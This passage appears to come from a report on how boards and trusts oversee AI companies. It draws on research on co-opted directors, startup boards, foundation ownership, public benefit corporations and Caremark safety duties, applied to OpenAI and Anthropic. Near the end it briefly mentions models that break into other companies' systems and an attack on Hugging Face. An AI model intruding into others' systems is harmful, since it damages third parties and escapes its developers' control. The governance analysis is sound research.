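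Three companies are also very few to generalise from, and Ben & Jerry's had twenty fairly peaceful years first. Fried and Reiter exclude firms such as the chocolate maker Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk, which charitable bodies have controlled without comparable fights, because those bodies need the company's profits to fund their work. The distinction is fair, but the OpenAI Foundation's charitable plans also depend on the value of its stake in OpenAI Group. The Foundation is therefore partly like the charitable bodies that control those firms, which makes it less likely than Ben & Jerry's board to do too much and more likely to do too little.

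### Who checks the guardians

In September 2026 Magnum alleged in a court filing that Mittal was abusive and discriminatory, appointed friends to the board over independent candidates, and channelled about $350,000 from the foundation to the Oakland Institute, a nonprofit she had founded (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026). Her lawyer called this character assassination and said that Unilever executives had earlier dismissed the allegations as slander. Mittal is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation.

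No court has ruled on these allegations, and Magnum made them while defending itself against a lawsuit over Mittal's removal. But the structure would have made such conduct easy. The independent directors chose one another, so a chair with a friendly majority could fill every vacancy with allies. A director who suspected a conflict of interest could complain only to colleagues or to the owner. Mittal had been a trustee of the foundation since 2012 and chaired the company's board from 2018.

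Unilever was a poor judge because it also wanted the board to be quiet. The trustees could see its demand for an audit of the foundation as retaliation, and Unilever could take their resistance as a sign that they had something to hide. Both sides may have been right, but an outsider can't easily tell.

An AI company's guardian could misuse its power in similar ways, such as by blocking a model for political reasons or steering contracts to a friend. But anyone who can remove a corrupt guardian can usually remove an inconvenient one too. A state attorney general, who can act against OpenAI's Foundation, at least has no stake in the company's profits. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, but they vote on one another's reappointment.

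Rules that take effect automatically are safer than either, if they are written before a dispute. If the 2000 agreement had included a nine-year term limit, long-serving directors would have retired one by one, and their independent colleagues would have chosen the replacements. Magnum introduced the same limit during a lawsuit, when it removed the chair and two other directors at once.

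## What research finds about outside directors and mission-protecting boards

Too few AI companies have had mission-protecting boards to compare statistically. There is much more research on ordinary companies, and some of it bears directly on when an outside director will stand up to the people running the business. On questions that research doesn't cover, legal scholars have mostly had to rely on theory and a few court cases.

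### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

Stock exchanges judge directors' independence by their employment and business ties. In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) more simply checked whether a director joined before or after the chief executive took office. They call the later arrivals co-opted, because a chief executive usually has some say in choosing them. In their sample of American companies in the S&P 1500 index from 1996 to 2010, the average board had about ten members. By the usual definition, 69% of directors were independent, but 47% were co-opted.

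Boards are normally more likely to dismiss a chief executive after the company's shares have done badly. This link weakened by almost two-thirds when the proportion of co-opted directors, those appointed after the chief executive took office, rose by one standard deviation. On a ten-person board, that means going from about five co-opted directors to eight. Chief executives with more co-opted boards also earned more, and their companies spent more on buildings and equipment. The proportion of independent directors explained hardly any of this. Independent directors who had arrived before the chief executive were associated with stronger oversight, and those who had arrived afterwards with weaker oversight.

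A successful chief executive might both keep the job and gain influence over appointments, which would produce the same pattern even if co-option had no effect. Coles and colleagues used a rule change to test this. After 2002 the main US stock exchanges required a majority of each company's directors to be independent, so companies that fell short had to appoint new ones under the sitting chief executive. Their boards became more co-opted for reasons unrelated to performance, and the results mostly held. But the measure of dismissal is crude because it counts every chief executive who left before age 60.

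By this standard, the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 was unusually independent of him. According to the timeline in Fan and Nguyen's article, only one of its six members (17%), Helen Toner, had joined since he became chief executive in 2019. Nine of the 11 directors (82%) on the OpenAI Foundation's board in late October 2026 had joined since then, about one standard deviation above the study's average. If the finding carries over, the current board is much less likely than the old one to dismiss him. But Altman had co-chaired the board since 2015 and may have influenced the earlier appointments. And Toner, the one co-opted director, voted to dismiss him.

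The measure works badly for Anthropic. It uses when a director joined as a proxy for the chief executive's influence over the appointment, but Anthropic created the Trust to give that influence to someone else. The measure would count all four of the Trust's directors as co-opted because they joined while Dario Amodei was chief executive, even though the trustees chose them.

Coles and colleagues also studied how well boards served shareholders. A safety mission sometimes needs a board that doesn't put shareholders first, because a chief executive who delays a launch may lose investors money and want allies on the board. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* links such boards to more innovation, apparently because managers worry less that a failed project will end their careers. The same protection could shelter a slow and expensive safety programme, but it doesn't help when the chief executive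 wants to launch.

Other findings are mixed, according to the review *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*. *Not clawing the hand that feeds you* is closer to the AI case because it concerns rules that restrain a company's own managers. It reports that co-opted boards are less likely to adopt rules for taking back executives' pay, especially if a co-opted director sits on the pay committee. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (2025) also links co-opted boards to takeover defences, which can protect a mission from a bidder but protect the chief executive's job equally well.

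### Outsiders with the deciding vote

Startups backed by venture capital often have an outside director even though no law requires one. The investors already sit on the board and know the business, so they don't need an outsider to watch the managers. Broughman (2010), in *The Role of Independent Directors in Startup Firms*, argues that the outside director's job is to arbitrate between founders and investors.

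In *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, Ewens and Malenko (2025) traced the boards of 7,780 startups between 2002 and 2017. After the first round of funding, founders and other executives controlled 47% of boards. After the second, 36% of boards had shared control, meaning neither executives nor investors had a majority and outside directors could settle a dispute. The median board then had two executives, two investors and one outsider. By the fourth round, investors controlled 62% of boards.

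Companies were 19% more likely to have an outsider with the deciding vote when a first-round investor had a record of replacing chief executives, and less likely when the investor had backed the founder before. Both results fit Broughman's theory, since founders and investors who expect to disagree have more use for an arbitrator. They elect the outside director together, according to *Board dynamics over startup life cycle*, ECGI's summary of the research.

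Broughman (2013), in *Independent Directors and Shared Board Control in Venture Finance*, models a board on which an independent director holds the deciding vote as a game similar to final-offer arbitration. In that kind of arbitration, the arbitrator must choose one side's proposal without changing it, so each side has a reason to propose something the arbitrator could accept. Suppose Larkfield's managers want to release a model now and its safety-minded directors want six months of tests. If a neutral seventh director holds the deciding vote, the managers might offer two months of tests and the safety-minded directors might ask for three.

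Anthropic's seventh seat looks similar, because the Trust and a committee that the founders probably control must agree on who fills it, but the analogy has limits. Startup boards mostly disagree about things like when to sell the company, where a compromise can leave both sides fairly well off. But compromising on two months of safety tests may be worthless if a model's dangerous behaviour takes four months to find. Both sides of a startup's board also have money in the company, so a deal that satisfies them may still be bad for everyone else.

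Ewens and Malenko also found that investors get less control when companies need less of their money. Amazon's cloud service, launched in 2006, let some kinds of startup rent computers instead of buying them, and investors became less likely to control those startups' boards. AI developers need far more capital than these startups did, so by the same reasoning, investors should control their boards. OpenAI and Anthropic have avoided this, probably because so many investors wanted to fund them. Their boards' independence may therefore depend on continued investor demand, at least for OpenAI, which still has to write the terms of any stock market listing.

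### Companies that foundations own

Charitable foundations control some large European companies, including the Danish brewer Carlsberg. Economists and lawyers who study these companies, mainly using Danish data, have found that they are reasonably profitable and that foundation ownership seems to help them resist short-term pressure and keep to the foundation's purpose. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* summarises these findings, chiefly those of Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen.

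Directors' separation from management and their sense of ownership both seem to matter. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that foundation-controlled companies benefit from keeping the foundation's directors somewhat separate from the company's managers, and do best when those directors think of themselves as "virtual owners". OpenAI does poorly on separation, because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. Anthropic's trustees are separate, but according to the chapter, people with one-year terms are unlikely to come to feel like owners. That worry is probably overstated, because trustees can serve more than one term, and Neil Buddy Shah has served since 2023.

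The Danish evidence on survival is encouraging. There is less evidence on whether foundations would refuse profit for the public's sake, because researchers could measure profit most easily and a brewer's foundation seldom has to decide whether to give up a large part of the company's income for that reason. The foundations studied are also ones that kept control of successful companies, often for generations, and any that gave in early or ruined the business would be harder to find. American evidence is scarce because few US companies have had such owners since the 1970s.

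### What is known about public benefit corporations

Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, cites a count of 707 investments in Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs) between 2013 and 2019, most of them by venture capital firms and other typical startup investors. Venture capital firms made about 50,000 investments overall in that period. So investors will fund a PBC, but in those years they rarely did.

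None of this measures whether PBC directors turn down profit more often than other directors. A fair test would be hard to design because founders choose the status themselves. If PBCs did behave better, their founders might have behaved better without the status. Weiss lists commercial reasons that scholars have offered for its popularity among technology companies: it may appeal to younger customers and staff, help ward off regulation, and make long-term plans easier to defend against shareholders. xAI's year as a benefit corporation also suggests that the status alone is weak evidence of how a company will behave.

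Weiss thinks PBC status adds little even in theory, because the business judgment rule already protects cautious directors and a company can write veto rights into its charter without it. This is mostly right, though the status matters in a sale, as *Drakes Landing* showed.

### Three markets that pull on the mission

In Hart and Zingales's theory of amoral drift, the threat of a takeover pushes boards to behave badly. They add that drift can occur even without a bidder, because many directors believe they have a duty to maximise the share price. Their remedies include charter provisions, shares with unequal voting rights, and boards like those of charitable foundations.

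*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* identifies the market for staff as another source of pressure to pursue profit. Employees who receive only a salary usually want the company to be cautious, because they could lose their jobs if it fails. Owning shares gives them the opposite incentive, because they gain a great deal if a gamble succeeds. Startups pay in shares because they have little else to offer, and the value of OpenAI employees' shares nearly tripled in the year before a sale in February 2024. The employees the company most needs to keep therefore come to want what profit-seeking investors want.

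Investors can refuse to fund a company that restrains itself. OpenAI's cap on returns was meant to make investors less focused on profit, but Weiss points out that many AI investors care more about other goals. Deals involving corporate investors accounted for 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI startups in 2023. In a survey of 79 corporate investment arms, only 11% put financial returns ahead of strategic aims such as early access to technology, which a cap on returns doesn't address. Microsoft cared about its returns from OpenAI, but it also wanted models to sell and customers for its computers.

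The chapter suggests paying staff partly in shares, with the number depending on whether safety goals are met over three years. It notes, however, that someone has to measure safety, and that a danger may surface long after the three years are over. Staff might also hide incidents to keep their bonuses. Another idea is a bond that the company need not repay if it keeps to its mission, or one that turns into shares if it doesn't. Either bond would make it expensive to drift from the mission, but the company would need lenders who care enough about the mission to accept a poor return.

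The chapter predicts that both OpenAI and Anthropic will probably drift from their missions. Events since early 2025 partly support this. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and OpenAI removed its profit caps, but the nonprofit kept control of OpenAI and gained written powers over safety. The prediction is also hard to refute, because a critic can see almost any step towards revenue as drift, while a director can see the same step as funding for the mission.

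### When an honest guardian gives in

Weiss shows that even a guardian who cares only about the public may yield to an investor. For example, a startup might have no cash and only one investor. The guardian wants to add a safety feature that would make the product worth 10 more units to society. The investor threatens to stop all funding unless the company releases the product immediately, without the feature. If the funding stops, the company closes, which is worth zero. The guardian's best choice depends on whether the product is already worth more than zero to society.

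| Value to society without the feature | Value with it | Guardian left alone | Guardian under pressure | Loss from the pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | No release (0) | No release (0) | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Release with the feature (5) | Company closes (0) | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release with the feature (15) | Release without it (5) | 10 |

The guardian gives in only when the product does more good than harm even without the feature. Given the threat, this is the right decision, though it could look like corruption or cowardice from outside. Weiss concludes that only a "fundamentalist" who put minimising risk above everything else would be immune to the threat, and that such a person would hurt society by blocking useful products.

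The example assumes that closing the company does no harm. OpenAI's directors could not assume this in 2023, because the staff would have built much the same models at Microsoft. If a rival would release a version worth −8 once the company closed, an honest guardian would release a product worth −5 as the lesser evil. Anthropic used this reasoning when it dropped its promise to pause, with competitors playing the role that the investor plays in the example.

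But the investor in the example may be bluffing. Closing the company would destroy the investment, while the safety feature makes the product only somewhat less profitable. An investor who expected the guardian to refuse would do better to pay for the feature. A reputation for stubbornness therefore helps even a guardian who would privately prefer to compromise. Cash also helps, and Anthropic has enough to call such a bluff far more easily than Weiss's startup could.

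Weiss also doubts that a guardian would be workable for many companies. Investors who can't control when the company is sold will pay less for its shares or choose another startup, and founders may work less hard for a company that can dismiss them on debatable safety grounds. OpenAI and Anthropic could ignore these problems because they had famous founders and eager investors. Their experience is a poor guide to what would happen at a typical startup, and Weiss opposes making their structures an industry standard.

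### What courts expect, and a proposal to require more

Delaware law requires directors to try to stay informed about serious dangers. Under a doctrine named after the 1996 *Caremark* case, they breach their duty of loyalty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a reporting system, or if they knowingly ignore the warnings it produces. Shareholders rarely win these cases, but two lawsuits over safety progressed further than most.

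In 2015, a listeria outbreak in products from Blue Bell Creameries, which made only ice cream, killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's lawsuit go ahead in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board's minutes did not show that directors had heard about them. The court held that government inspections did not replace the board's duty to have its own system for monitoring safety.

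A lower Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and by the shareholders' account it treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Both rulings came before trial, so neither court found that the directors had broken the law.

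Model safety is about as central to an AI company as food safety was to Blue Bell. OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety committees, so they would probably pass the first part of the test. The warnings before the Hugging Face attack apparently never reached OpenAI's directors. These rulings dealt with that kind of gap, but a shareholder would have to prove bad faith, not just a flawed system. The doctrine also does little about a board that hears every warning and lawfully releases the model anyway. Shareholders sue over the company's losses, so harm to the public counts only if it costs the company money.

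Fan and Nguyen want state law to require every AI startup to have a safety committee modeled on the audit, pay and nominating committees of listed companies. The committee would have three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. It would recommend a compliance framework to the full board, require regular audits and consult experts from inside and outside the company. The trade association for venture capital firms might publish a list of candidates.

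Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic fills its safety committee with such experts. But OpenAI's committee can halt a release, a power that Fan and Nguyen don't propose giving theirs. A startup's founders and investors would presumably choose the three experts, perhaps from a list kept by an investors' association. The stock exchanges' 2002 rule change made some boards more co-opted, and Fan and Nguyen's rule could do the same. A company could also avoid their rule by incorporating in a state without it.

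The proposal would still help at companies that have no such committee. Three experts with a right to audits might have learned about ChatGPT before its release, even if they could not have stopped it.

### Safety experts or executives

Weiss distinguishes conflict costs, the harm a board does when its members want the wrong thing, from competence costs, the harm it does when they misjudge the facts. Outsiders with no stake in profits reduce conflict costs but may increase competence costs, because they haven't spent years on the technology as the founders have. An outside director who distrusts the founders may block a product that they correctly describe as safe. The director is less likely to dismiss a correct warning that a product is unsafe, since founders have no obvious reason to lie when they warn against their own profitable product.

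The skills a director needs depend on the danger. Losing control of an AI system that targets missiles would obviously be a disaster, but judging how likely that is takes technical knowledge. A music recommender is easy to understand, but its effect on a culture over time is hard to judge. OpenAI's and Anthropic's most serious recent problems, such as models that break into other companies' systems, mostly call for technical knowledge, which favours people like Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano over bankers.

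However, specialist directors may lack standing with people outside their field. Of the three outside directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, only Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of a well-known company, stayed on the board. This is only one case, and Microsoft's offer to hire the staff would have been a serious problem for a board of famous executives too. But those executives might have known whom to call right after the dismissal.

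Ewens and Malenko found that outside directors who join a startup late have typically held several executive jobs and sat on the boards of public companies, and that they tend to join shortly before the startup goes public. Their role at that stage seems to be more to advise than to settle disputes. OpenAI's appointment of two bank chief executives in 2026 fits this pattern. Such directors can tell an investor or a chief executive something unwelcome and be taken seriously. But their companies also buy from or invest in the AI industry, and directors recruited to help a company grow may not expect to have to slow it down.

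Boeing's case shows that a board needs directors who understand the safety risks, however distinguished its members are. Its board had many former chief executives and senior officials, and in the settlement the company agreed to add a director with safety expertise.

Too few safety researchers sit on company boards to compare them statistically with executives. Research on co-opted boards suggests that a director's background may matter less than who chose the director. A safety researcher recruited by the chief executive could be easier to persuade than a banker recruited by the trustees.
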